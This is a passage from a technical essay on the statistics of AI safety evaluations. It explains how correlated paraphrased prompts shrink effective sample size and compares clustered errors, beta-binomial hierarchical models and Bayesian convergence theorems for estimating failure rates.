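Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two samples from the same family, s̄ is the average score over the whole test, and the sum covers every ordered pair within each family. The square root of the result is the clustered standard error. At a failure rate of 5%, two failures in the same family add 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, to the sum. A failure paired with a pass subtracts about 0.05, and two passes add almost nothing. The clustered error is larger when failures fall in the same families. It is about the same as the naive error if results within families are unrelated. If all the results within each family are identical, each family counts as one observation.

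For the log with failures in 11 families, the naive standard error is 0.98 percentage points and the clustered one is 1.88. The approximate 95% interval widens from 3.1–6.9% to 1.3–8.7%. A true rate slightly above the 1% that evaluators A and B expected is now plausible.

Anthropic reports that clustered standard errors on popular evaluations can be over three times as large as naive ones. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of sample size, a test whose standard error is three times as large is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent samples. Miller's measurements on Anthropic models show how much this ratio varies. The last two columns below are calculated from his ratios.

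| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered error / naive error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

The threefold figure comes from DROP, while on RACE-H the correction makes little difference. MGSM is closest to the running example because each of its families contains ten versions of one question. Its design effect implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic for translated maths problems. But harmful answers are much rarer than wrong answers to maths problems, and may be more or less strongly correlated.

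Anthropic warns that researchers who ignore these corrections may detect a difference between two models when none exists, and Miller argues that the confidence intervals in the Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension tests.

### What similar wording shows

An outside evaluator may not know which prompts came from the same template, so Llewellyn and colleagues look for groups of related prompts in the text itself. They turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then use the Hopkins statistic to measure how clustered the prompts are.

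The calculation takes a random sample of the prompts and the same number of artificial points scattered uniformly over the same space. It finds the distance u from each artificial point to the nearest prompt, and the distance w from each sampled prompt to the nearest other prompt. The statistic is the sum of the u distances divided by the sum of all the u and w distances. If the prompts are scattered at random, u and w are similar and the result is near 0.5. If the prompts form tight clumps, w is small and the result approaches 1.

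The 15 benchmarks or subsets in the study scored from 0.61 to 0.90. The lowest score was for the copyright prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the highest was for the world history questions in MMLU, a multi-subject exam. Four subsets of Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses, scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

These scores use only the text of the prompts, so they show that the prompts are similar but not that a model's failures on them coincide. The comparison is also lenient, because uniformly scattered points need not correspond to anything a person would write, and many ordinary collections of text would probably look clumped beside them.

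Prompts with similar wording can fail separately, as many did in the study by Neuwinger and colleagues, and very different prompts can fail together. A question about poisons and a question about tax fraud share little vocabulary, but if both use the same role-play trick, a model that fails on one may well fail on the other. The correlation also depends on the model. A model that refuses a request in any wording would produce a different value of ρ on the same prompts than a model that reacts to particular words. An evaluator can use wording to propose families, but she needs the test results to estimate how correlated the outcomes within each family are.

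In a later experiment, Llewellyn and colleagues used a Bayesian model to infer the number of clusters from both the embeddings and the test results. They got the results by running the four Garak subsets, which have between 36 and 64 prompts each, 25 times on each of two 2.8-billion-parameter models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

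The upper figure may exaggerate the problem. The researchers assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same failure rate, so they count each cluster as one independent sample. If the rates within a cluster differ, additional prompts provide some new information, so the cluster should count as more than one sample. The models are also small, and the attacks succeeded in about 4% to 70% of runs, depending on the subset and the model. A current system with strong safeguards would give an evaluator far fewer failures to work with.

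### Too few failures, unknown families and crossed groups

With no failures, the naive and clustered standard errors are both zero, and ρ is undefined. With one failure, the formula gives a ρ of about zero however strongly the prompts are related, because there is no second failure to compare with the first. With two failures among the 500 prompts, ρ is about 0.11 and the effective sample size is 254 if both are in the same family; otherwise the effective sample size is 500.

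Even with 25 failures, the estimate of ρ is very uncertain. In the log that gave ρ = 0.30, nearly half of the clustered variance comes from the one family with seven failures. Without that family, ρ falls to 0.18, and the remaining 490 prompts provide about as much information as 187 independent ones.

An evaluator who has seen few failures can use a value of ρ from an earlier model, or estimate it from milder failures, such as partly compliant answers, which are more common. Either value could be wrong for serious failures of the new system. With Kaur's reporting template, evaluators can also report an upper bound on ρ instead of an estimate. In the running example, ρ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 give effective sample sizes of 500, 263, 135 and 50. If the families are independent of one another, the effective sample size is at least the number of families, whatever the value of ρ.

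This floor is only as reliable as the grouping. When the families are unknown, different methods can give different groupings, and even human labels are not always the best. On the Garak subset that tries to make a model output terminal control codes, Llewellyn and colleagues predicted held-out results better for both models by grouping prompts by shared words than by human labels. On the subset that asks a model to repeat a word forever, the human labels predicted better. An evaluator can try several plausible groupings and report how much the effective sample size changes.

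Groups that cut across one another are harder to handle. Suppose the developer wrote the ten wordings of each request by applying the same ten techniques, such as role play, the past tense or an encoded message. Each prompt belongs to one family of ten with the same request and another of 50 with the same technique. The request families are no longer independent of one another, which breaks an assumption behind both the design effect and Miller's formula.

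The derivation from the variance of a sum still works if it includes the pairs that share a technique. If the correlation is 0.3 between prompts with the same request and 0.1 between prompts with the same technique, the design effect becomes:

1 + (9 × 0.3) + (49 × 0.1) = 8.6

The 500 prompts are then worth about 58 independent ones. An evaluator who grouped them only by request would have calculated 135. Prompts that share a technique are less correlated than prompts that share a request, but their correlation has a larger effect because each prompt shares its technique with 49 others and its request with only nine.

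Even an accurate effective sample size can't replace n in every formula. Kaur points out that the design effect is an approximation based on variance, so using 135 in place of 500 in a binomial likelihood gives only a rough answer. She also objects to calculating an exact confidence interval from the effective sample size, since that interval requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends modelling the correlation within families directly instead.

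## Updating on results that come in families

With ρ = 0.3, the developer's 500 prompts carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. Using 135 instead of 500 for n lowers the data weight n / (n + s) from 83% to 57% for A and from 33% to 12% for B. A's best guess of the failure rate then falls from 4.3% to 3.3%, and B's falls from 2.3% to 1.5%.

Dividing n by the design effect of 3.7 gives the results the same weight as multiplying the prior strength s by 3.7. With these prompts, A's prior is as hard to move as a prior worth 370 samples would be with independent prompts, and B's is as hard to move as one worth 3,700. A prior worth far fewer samples than the number of prompts may still have a strong influence if the prompts come from only a few families.

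When B treated the prompts as independent, she ended with an 80% probability that the failure rate was above 2%. When she used the effective sample size, she ended with about 8%, a difference that can reverse a decision.

### Why more paraphrases stop helping

Suppose a test has J families of m prompts each. Dividing the total, Jm, by the design effect gives:

effective sample size = Jm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = J / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

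As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the effective sample size approaches J/ρ, which it never exceeds. For 50 families with ρ = 0.3, the limit is 167. If the observed failure rate stays at 5%, adding wordings to the same 50 requests has this effect:

| Wordings per request | Prompts | Effective sample size | Data weight, A | Data weight, B | A's best guess | B's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
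| 1 | 50 | 50 | 33% | 5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 500 | 135 | 57% | 12% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 163 | 62% | 14% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| No limit | No limit | 167 | 62.5% | 14.3% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Going from 500 prompts to 5,000 barely changes either estimate. For the data to count as much as B's prior, the developer would need 370 requests with ten wordings each, and more than 300 requests no matter how many wordings each one had.

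### Giving each family its own failure rate

Using the effective sample size in a Beta update is only a shortcut. It replaces 25 failures in 500 prompts with 6.8 failures in 135, which is not a possible test result. It also treats ρ as known and discounts every result equally, whether a failure is the only one in its family or the seventh.

A hierarchical model avoids these problems by giving each family its own failure rate and treating those rates as draws from a population of rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, use a version that suits pass-or-fail tests. For family t, with m prompts and y failures, it is:

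- y ~ Binomial(m, θₜ)
- θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))
- θ ~ Beta(a, b)
- d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

The first line describes the prompts within a family, which are independent once the family's rate θₜ is fixed. The second describes how rates vary between families. Their average is θ, the rate the evaluator wants to know, and d controls how tightly they cluster around it. The third line is the evaluator's prior on θ. A would use Beta(1, 99) and B would use Beta(10, 990), while Bowyer and colleagues use the flat Beta(1, 1). The last line is a prior on d, which is equivalent to a prior on ρ because ρ = 1/(d + 1) in this model. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to d = 2.33.

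Averaging over the unknown family rates gives a beta-binomial distribution for the number of failures in each family. An evaluator can use it to update θ without estimating each family's rate θₜ, though she can also estimate those rates. With θ = 5% and ρ = 0.3, a request that failed in seven of its ten wordings has an estimated rate of 58%, and one that never failed has an estimated rate of 0.9%. In this method, which statisticians call partial pooling, each estimate lies between the family's observed failure rate and the overall rate.

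### How the model counts failures and passes

Suppose the evaluator is comparing overall failure rates of 5% and 1%. The first failure in a family is five times as probable at 5% as at 1%. But once one wording has failed, the next fails with probability 33.5% if the overall rate is 5% and 30.7% if it is 1%. A second failure therefore multiplies the odds in favor of 5% by only 1.09, because it mostly confirms that this request is a weak spot and is little evidence of how common weak spots are.

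In a family with no failures, successive passes lose value more gradually than under the effective-sample-size shortcut. The tenth pass provides about a fifth as much evidence about the overall rate as the first. Together, the ten passes count as about 4.3 independent passes, compared with 2.7 under the shortcut.

The log in the running example had failures in 11 families. If ρ is held at 0.3, the beta-binomial likelihood for this log is almost the same as for 11 failures in 200 independent samples. The failing families contribute roughly one failure each, including the family with seven. The three ways of handling the log lead to different conclusions:

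| Treatment of the 500 prompts | Equivalent independent evidence | A's best guess | B's best guess | B's probability of a rate above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 failures in 500 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 80% |
| Effective sample size | 6.8 failures in 135 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | about 11 failures in 200 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 24% |

The shortcut is better than ignoring dependence, at least for B, but it isn't a safe approximation. It gives too little weight to the data, and because A and B both started with an optimistic prior, this makes the system look safer than the full model does.

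### A clean result from 52 families

The same comparison applies to a test without failures. Kaur's calculation for 520 clean prompts assumed roughly independent trials. Suppose the prompts instead form 52 families of ten with ρ = 0.1. If the failure rate is 1%, the probability that all 520 prompts pass would be 0.99^520, or 0.5%, if they were independent. The shortcut uses an effective sample size of 274 and puts that probability at 0.99^274, or 6.4%.

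Under the beta-binomial model, each prompt's chance of failure falls with every earlier pass in its family. After k passes it is dθ / (d + k), so a whole family of ten passes with probability:

(1 − dθ/d) × (1 − dθ/(d + 1)) × … × (1 − dθ/(d + 9))

With θ = 1% and d = 9, each family passes with probability 93.2%, so all 52 pass with probability 2.6%. This is about five times the probability under independence, but less than half the shortcut estimate. Repeating the calculation at a failure rate of 0.5% shows how much the clean result changes the odds between the two rates, if ρ is the same at both.

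| ρ | Chance of a clean result at a 1% rate, beta-binomial | The same, by the shortcut | Odds on 1% against 0.5% divided by, beta-binomial | The same, by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 24% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The two methods agree when the samples in a family are unrelated or identical, and differ in between.

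With ρ = 0.3, a clean family of ten counts as 4.3 samples under the beta-binomial model, which is more than the 1/ρ limit of 3.3. The limit applies to the precision of the measured rate. The model's extra information comes from assuming that family rates follow a Beta distribution, in which no rate is exactly zero. Under this assumption, a clean family of 100 wordings would count as about 9.3 samples. If the system blocks some requests however they are worded, the assumption is false and the model overstates the evidence from long clean runs. An evaluator with large clean families should check whether a model that allows for blocked requests gives a similar answer before relying on this extra information.

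### The prior on the spread between families

An evaluator who carefully chooses her prior on the overall rate may still accept a default prior on the spread between families and overlook what it implies. The Gamma(1, 1) prior of Bowyer and colleagues gives ρ a median of 0.59 and only a 10% chance of being below 0.3. This prior is pessimistic for paraphrases that may be only weakly related.

A second default comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software package for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of AI tests. In one of their models, the parameter corresponding to d has a Gamma(1, 0.1) prior. If 0.1 is a rate, as is the convention in the software they use, the median ρ is 0.13 and there is a 79% chance that ρ is below 0.3.

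A test with no failures provides almost no information about ρ, so this choice largely determines the result. The clean result from 52 families divides the odds on a 1% rate by only 1.8 when averaged over the Gamma(1, 1) prior, and by about 3 when averaged over Gamma(1, 0.1). Two evaluators with identical priors on the failure rate could therefore disagree about the same clean result because their software has different defaults.

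The prior on the spread also matters when there are failures but few families. Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in two domains, using 1,257 coding responses and 6,768 reasoning responses. Their model draws each domain's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of a correct response divided by the probability of an incorrect one) from a normal distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1. Two domains provide only one difference from which to estimate the standard deviation.

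Here there were enough responses to override the prior. The estimated accuracies were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Differences this large would have been almost impossible if the standard deviation had been 0.1. With only 20 responses per domain and the standard deviation held at 0.1, each domain's own responses would have received at most about 5% of the weight in its estimate, and the two estimates would have been nearly identical.

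Using the same prior for families of attack prompts would nearly amount to assuming independence. At an average failure rate of 5%, a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds puts about two thirds of families between roughly 4.5% and 5.5%, which implies a ρ of about 0.0005. A ρ of 0.3 requires a standard deviation of roughly 2. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from her priors before looking at the data and judges whether they are plausible. Such a check would reveal the problem, because the simulated families would all fail at nearly the same rate.

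Dropping the population of rates and giving each family a separate flat prior is worse. Fifty Beta(1, 1) priors add 50 imaginary failures and 50 imaginary passes, so in the running example the average of the 50 estimated family rates would be 75/600, or 12.5%, although only 5% of the prompts failed. Separate flat priors on the family rates therefore imply a strong belief about their average.

Published analyses suggest that the choice of method can matter a lot. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes 4% of the variation in results to differences between agents in a classical mixed model and 47% in the Bayesian counterpart. The Bayesian figures are posterior means, which a few very large values can inflate when there are few groups, although this may not be the explanation here. An evaluator can at least check whether her conclusion holds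 under a different statistical model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial of AI assistance with five biology tasks, fitted models that treated the tasks separately and models that partially pooled them, then chose between these models by how well they predicted held-out data.

### How well hierarchical models perform

Bowyer and colleagues tested whether intervals contain the true rate as often as they should. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent samples approximately follows a normal distribution. They argue that this approximation fails for tests with fewer than a few hundred samples. On a 20-question benchmark of tool use, for example, it produced some intervals that extended beyond 100% and others with zero width.

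One simulation study of grouped questions used tests with 2, 6, 20 and 60 families of five questions each. Each experiment drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 tests of each size for every rate. The study compared nominal confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% with the share of intervals that contained the true value. Only the Bayesian interval from the hierarchical model contained it as often as the nominal level implied at every test size. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, produced intervals that were too narrow when there were few families.

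The researchers drew the simulated rates from the same priors that the Bayesian model used, so a correctly calculated Bayesian interval was certain to have the right coverage on average. The failure of the other intervals is more informative than this success, as are the additional simulations in which the prior did not match. In those, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as the intervals based on the central limit theorem, particularly for small tests. The main simulations also drew overall rates evenly between 0 and 100%, so most of them provide little evidence about failure rates near 1%.

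Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on the 165 tasks in GAIA, aiming for ten attempts per task and model, and obtained 11,650 results. On most tasks, a model's attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial statistical model fitted these results better than an otherwise identical binomial one, according to a score that estimates how well each would predict new data.

This supports allowing for strong dependence between repeated attempts. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the binomial model also had a separate effect for each task, and its prior favoured small differences between tasks. A wider prior might have let the model fit the all-or-nothing pattern better.

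*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* builds on *HiBayES* to compare hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning with estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole families. The hierarchical estimates changed a quarter as much with the amount of data. This stability doesn't show that they are accurate, since a strong prior also makes estimates stable. Using real and simulated benchmark data, the US standards agency NIST finds in its report AI 800-3 that related regression models estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods when the models are well specified. They also depend on more assumptions, though an analyst can check some of them.

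### Which failure rate the test estimates

Everything so far has treated the 50 requests as a sample from a larger population. An evaluator may instead want the failure rate on these 50 requests alone, for example to compare two versions of a system on the same test. She can then make her estimate as precise as she likes by adding more wordings of each request, because she doesn't have to allow for requests outside the test.

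Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With J families, the variance of the measured rate as an estimate of the population rate is:

(variance between family rates + average sampling variance within a family) / J

More attempts per family reduce only the second term. In the running example, with ρ = 0.3 and a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points for the population rate and 0.8 points for the rate on these 50 requests. Unlimited wordings would eliminate the error in the rate on these 50 requests, but would reduce the error in the population rate only to 1.7 points. The J/ρ limit therefore applies to claims about the population.

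Llewellyn and colleagues' model estimates a rate closer to the one for the observed families. Its prior on the number of clusters is centred on about half the number of prompts, and its overall rate is the unweighted average of the cluster rates.

Weighting families equally, rather than prompts, can change the measured failure rate even with unlimited data. Suppose ten families of 30 prompts fail 10% of the time and 40 families of five fail 2.5% of the time. The rate over all 500 prompts is 7%, but the average over the 50 families is 4%. Both rates are correct, but the first describes the developer's mix of prompts and the second describes a family picked at random. Users may send requests in proportions that match neither.

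Leaving out the uncertainty about unobserved families can also make intervals narrower. On prompts that try to elicit terminal control codes, the naive estimate of the failure rate for one of the two small models was 31%, with an interval of 22% to 40%. The clustered model gave 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%. With human labels for the clusters, the estimate was 20%, and the interval had no width after rounding. An evaluator who wants the population rate should be wary of a correction for dependence that shrinks the interval by more than three quarters.

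The clustered model also narrowed the gap between the two AI models' failure rates on these prompts. The naive rates were 31% and 21%, while the clustered estimates were 26% and 24%.

Llewellyn and colleagues report that their main version reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73% across the tests. They measured this on held-out prompts, but divided the data so that each human-labelled cluster was represented across the splits. The results therefore support using clusters to predict results on more prompts of the same kinds, but they don't show that the model would correctly predict the failure rate on new families, which an evaluator needs to generalise beyond the requests in the test.

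Even a model that includes the uncertainty between families assumes that the tested families are a fair sample. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If users choose the first task three times as often as the second, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. A benchmark that contained each task once would give 50%, and repeating both tasks equally would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 35%.

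## What the convergence theorems guarantee, with and without independence

Bayesians' standard answer to the complaint that priors are arbitrary is that evaluators who start from different priors will agree once they have enough data. Several theorems support this answer, but they differ in whether they require independent samples and in what the evaluators end up agreeing about.

### Doob and Schwartz on learning the true rate

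Joseph Doob's 1949 consistency theorem applies to samples that are i.i.d. given an unknown quantity, such as a failure rate, if different values of that quantity give the possible results different probabilities (identifiability). The posterior then concentrates around the true value, except possibly for a set of values to which the prior gave probability zero (Liang, 2022, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*).

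That exception can include every value but one. If an evaluator's prior puts all its probability on a single value, she will never learn that another value is true, yet the theorem still holds because she gave all the others probability zero. Doob's theorem therefore shows only that the evaluator is certain, before the test, that the data will lead her to the truth. A colleague who doubts her prior has no reason to share that certainty.

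The exception matters less if she considers a finite or countable list of hypotheses. For i.i.d. data, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove that the probability of the true hypothesis tends to 1 if it is on the list and has a prior above zero. They also show what determines the speed. On average, each sample adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the truth against a rival. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the samples come from the true hypothesis. For a true failure rate of 5% and a rival of 1%, it is:

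0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.041

At that pace, the odds on the truth grow tenfold about every 56 prompts. If the true failure rate is 0.5% and the rival is 1%, tenfold growth takes about 1,490 prompts. Kaur's figure of 458 for the same two rates assumes that the system passes every prompt, but a system with a 0.5% failure rate would fail about twice in 458 prompts.

A failure rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so a countable list doesn't cover every case. Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 covers these larger sets of hypotheses and applies to a particular true distribution, with no exception for values the prior ignores. For i.i.d. samples, it has two conditions:

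- The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, with distance measured by KL divergence.
- Statistical tests exist that separate the truth from everything outside a given neighbourhood, with error probabilities that shrink exponentially as samples accumulate.

Both conditions are easy to meet when the unknown is a single failure rate. Any Beta prior meets the first for every rate strictly between 0 and 1, and counting failures meets the second, so A and B would both learn the true rate from enough independent prompts. The conditions are harder to meet when the unknown is a distribution, such as how failure rates vary across requests. For such problems, statisticians have found priors that seem to rule nothing out but whose posteriors never converge to the true distribution.

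### Bernstein–von Mises and the size of the remaining gap

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape of the posterior as well as where it concentrates. It applies when the model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, the likelihood changes smoothly with them, and the prior has positive, continuous density near their true values. After n i.i.d. samples, the posterior for a failure rate θ is approximately normal, centred on the observed rate, with variance θ(1 − θ)/n. This approximation does not depend on the prior, so an evaluator's 95% credible interval will nearly match a conventional confidence interval and will contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

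Evaluators can need far more data to agree on the probability that the failure rate exceeds a threshold than to reach similar best guesses of the rate. After 10,000 independent prompts with 5% failures, A's and B's best guesses are only 0.3 percentage points apart. But A puts the chance that the rate is above 4.8% at about 77%, while B puts it at about 21%.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains why. The difference between two posterior means shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the posteriors themselves narrow in proportion to 1/√n, so the difference relative to their width shrinks only as 1/√n. The lecture simulates two observers with priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after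 600 flips. By the same approximation, A and B would need about 1.7 million independent prompts before they differed by less than five percentage points on every statement about the failure rate.

The theorem also does not cover a true rate of exactly zero, which lies at the edge of the possible range. As clean results accumulate, the posterior concentrates near zero but never approaches a normal distribution. This is why B's estimate stays about ten times A's however many clean prompts they see.

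### Blackwell and Dubins on predictions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that doesn't require independence, exchangeability or an unknown failure rate. Two evaluators see the same stream of results, and each starts with a probability distribution over the entire infinite stream. If they agree on which events have probability zero, each is certain that their predictions will merge, meaning that after enough results they will give nearly the same probability to every event in the rest of the stream, including events that depend on infinitely many future results.

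The condition is called absolute continuity. It applies Cromwell's rule to whole streams of results, since an evaluator must not rule out anything her colleague considers possible. The condition can hold in only one direction. If B's distribution gives positive probability to everything A's does, but not the reverse, A is certain that their opinions will merge, while B need not be. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

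The proof uses the ratio between the probabilities that the two evaluators gave to the results so far. From either evaluator's point of view, this ratio settles at a finite positive limit. Their predictions must therefore converge, because new results would keep moving the ratio if the predictions kept differing. For Beta priors, the limit is the ratio of the two prior densities at the long-run failure rate. If the share of failures settles at 5%, A will have given the results about 1.4 billion times the probability that B gave them, but eventually they will predict the next batch about equally well.

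The theorem applies only if both evaluators see the same information. It does not apply, for example, if the developer shows evaluator A which prompts are paraphrases but gives evaluator B only a list of passes and failures.

Merging also concerns predictions, not hidden causes. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis about when harm occurs with one about when a system records harm as having occurred. As long as the recording works correctly, both make the same predictions, so the data don't change the prior odds between them. Two evaluators could therefore agree about every future entry in a test log and still disagree about what the entries mean.

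The theorem also does not cover a system with one fixed failure rate, as QuantEcon points out. A Beta prior assigns probability zero to any exact long-run rate, such as 5%, so a stream with that rate is among the exceptions the theorem allows. A and B do come to agree on such a stream, but this follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

A weaker kind of agreement is possible without absolute continuity. Suppose a third evaluator is certain that the failure rate is exactly 5%, and she is right. She and A will always disagree about whether the long-run share of failures will be exactly 5%, since she gives this probability 1 and A gives it probability 0. But A's predicted probability of failure on the next prompt still approaches 5%. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies this kind of convergence, which requires agreement only about events in the near future, and only at almost all times.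 This may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to predict results on the next batch of prompts.

### Lasting disagreement about families

Absolute continuity is easy to violate in an AI test. Suppose evaluator C treats all the prompts as exchangeable, while evaluator D treats the wordings of each request as a family with positively correlated results. Any finite log is possible under both models. But in an endless log of new requests, C is certain that two wordings of one request will fail together no more often than wordings of different requests, while D is certain that they will fail together more often. Each evaluator therefore gives probability zero to an outcome that the other considers certain.

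C's and D's predictions for the whole stream start as far apart as possible and stay that way. Suppose they agree that the overall failure rate is 5%, D has learned that ρ is 0.3, and the first wording of a new request has just failed. D gives the second wording a 33.5% chance of failing, while C still gives it about 5%. More data will not close this gap, because C's model cannot represent the correlation between wordings of the same request.

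If D instead gives some probability to C's model, the outcome depends on the data. If wordings prove to be unrelated, D's predictions merge with C's. If they prove to be correlated, the two sets of predictions end up at maximum distance. This is an example of the consensus-or-polarization law, which replaces absolute continuity with the milder condition that neither evaluator rules out any finite log that the other considers possible. Each is then certain that their predictions about the whole future will either merge completely or move as far apart as possible.

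C can avoid permanent disagreement by giving the family model some prior probability. At an overall failure rate of 5%, the log with failures in 11 families is about a billion times as probable with ρ = 0.3 as with independent prompts. Even if C had started with odds of one in a million on the family model, she would have ended at about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

### Moving apart before merging

Evaluators whose opinions will eventually merge can still move apart at first. *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures* (2023) studies priors over whole probability distributions, each with a parameter α that works like prior strength. Two Bayesians who start with the same guess but different confidence in it can disagree more after seeing some data, before their opinions merge at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of samples. A quantity closely related to their disagreement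 peaks at about √(α₁α₂) samples, where α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of their priors. The analysis only suggests that the disagreement itself behaves the same way.

For A's and B's best guesses, the formula is exact. Their prior means are equal, so the gap between their estimates is proportional to the difference in the weights they give the data:

n/(n + 100) − n/(n + 1,000) = 900n / [(n + 100)(n + 1,000)]

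This is largest at n = √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, where the gap peaked in the earlier calculation. After that, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

When prompts come in families of paraphrases, A and B may never reach the peak in their disagreement. With 50 requests and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed J/ρ, which is about 167. If the observed rate stays at 5% and both update on the effective sample size, the gap between their estimates grows with every added paraphrase, from 1.1 percentage points with one wording per request towards a limit of 1.9. The developer would need about 117 requests with ten wordings each to get past the peak.

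Evaluators may not foresee such a divergence, because each tends to expect the evidence to persuade the other. Liang presents a result by Kartik, Lee and Suen about two people whose priors differ in a consistent direction and who agree on how informative a test is. Each expects a more informative test to bring the other's estimate closer, on average, to her own prior estimate.

The undecided and wary evaluators fit this description. Suppose they will learn only whether a batch of 20 independent prompts is clean. The wary evaluator, who gives a 90% chance that the system is weak, expects the undecided one to move from 50% to 69% on average. The undecided evaluator expects the wary one to move from 90% to 79% on average. At most one of these expectations can match how the system behaves, so evaluators can both believe that more testing will bring agreement and still expect to agree on different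 answers.

### If the evaluator models the dependence

Convergence to the truth does not require independence either. Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations*, prove a general theorem for data that may be neither independent nor identically distributed. Its conditions resemble Schwartz's, with an added limit on how complex the set of hypotheses is:

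- Tests can separate the truth from distant alternatives with exponentially small errors.
- The prior puts enough probability near the truth.
- A limited number of small neighbourhoods can cover the relevant hypotheses.

The posterior then concentrates around the truth at a rate that depends on the complexity of the hypotheses and on how much prior probability lies near the truth. The prior therefore affects how fast evaluators learn, even where it does not affect what they eventually conclude.

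One application is to Markov chains, in which each result depends on the one before. Ghosal and van der Vaart assume that the dependence between two results fades quickly enough as they get further apart. Dependence also fades in a log sorted into families of ten, because results ten or more places apart always come from different requests.

The argument is even simpler for families. If the developer draws requests independently and uses the same procedure to write ten wordings of each, the ten results for a request can be treated as one observation, and these observations are i.i.d. An evaluator who uses the correct family model can then apply the theorems of Doob, Schwartz and Bernstein–von Mises, with the number of families in place of the number of prompts. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of families, so halving the error of 1.9 percentage points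 in the running example would take about 200 requests.

Adding more wordings of the same 50 requests doesn't have this effect. The first and thousandth wordings of a request are as strongly correlated as the first and second, so the dependence never fades. The testing condition also fails. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a population rate of 5% from one of 7%. Even if she knew the exact failure rate of each request, she would have only 50 observations of how rates vary across the population, so her chance of choosing the wrong population rate would stop falling at some level above zero.

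### If the evaluator ignores the dependence

An evaluator who treats paraphrases as independent uses a model that gives the true process probability zero. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, with i.i.d. observations, the posterior under such a model concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence among those the prior allows.

In Liang's example, an observer considers only two distributions for a signal, with probabilities of 4/5 and 1/2, when the true probability is 2/3. The KL divergence from the true distribution is about 0.021 for 4/5 and 0.025 for 1/2, so the observer becomes certain of 4/5. For an evaluator who allows only failure rates of 1% and 10%, the conclusion depends on whether the true rate is below or above about 3.97%. As data accumulate, she becomes certain of 1% if the true rate is 3.9% and of 10% if it is 4.1%, although both answers are false.

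If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior never converges. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the log-odds follow an unbiased random walk, so the observer comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each hypothesis infinitely often. The data are i.i.d., and convergence fails only because the true hypothesis has a prior of zero.

Berk's result also applies to families if each request's ten results count as one observation. Among models that treat prompts as independent, the one closest to the truth has a failure rate equal to the true overall rate. An evaluator who ignores dependence therefore still converges to the correct rate as the developer adds new requests.

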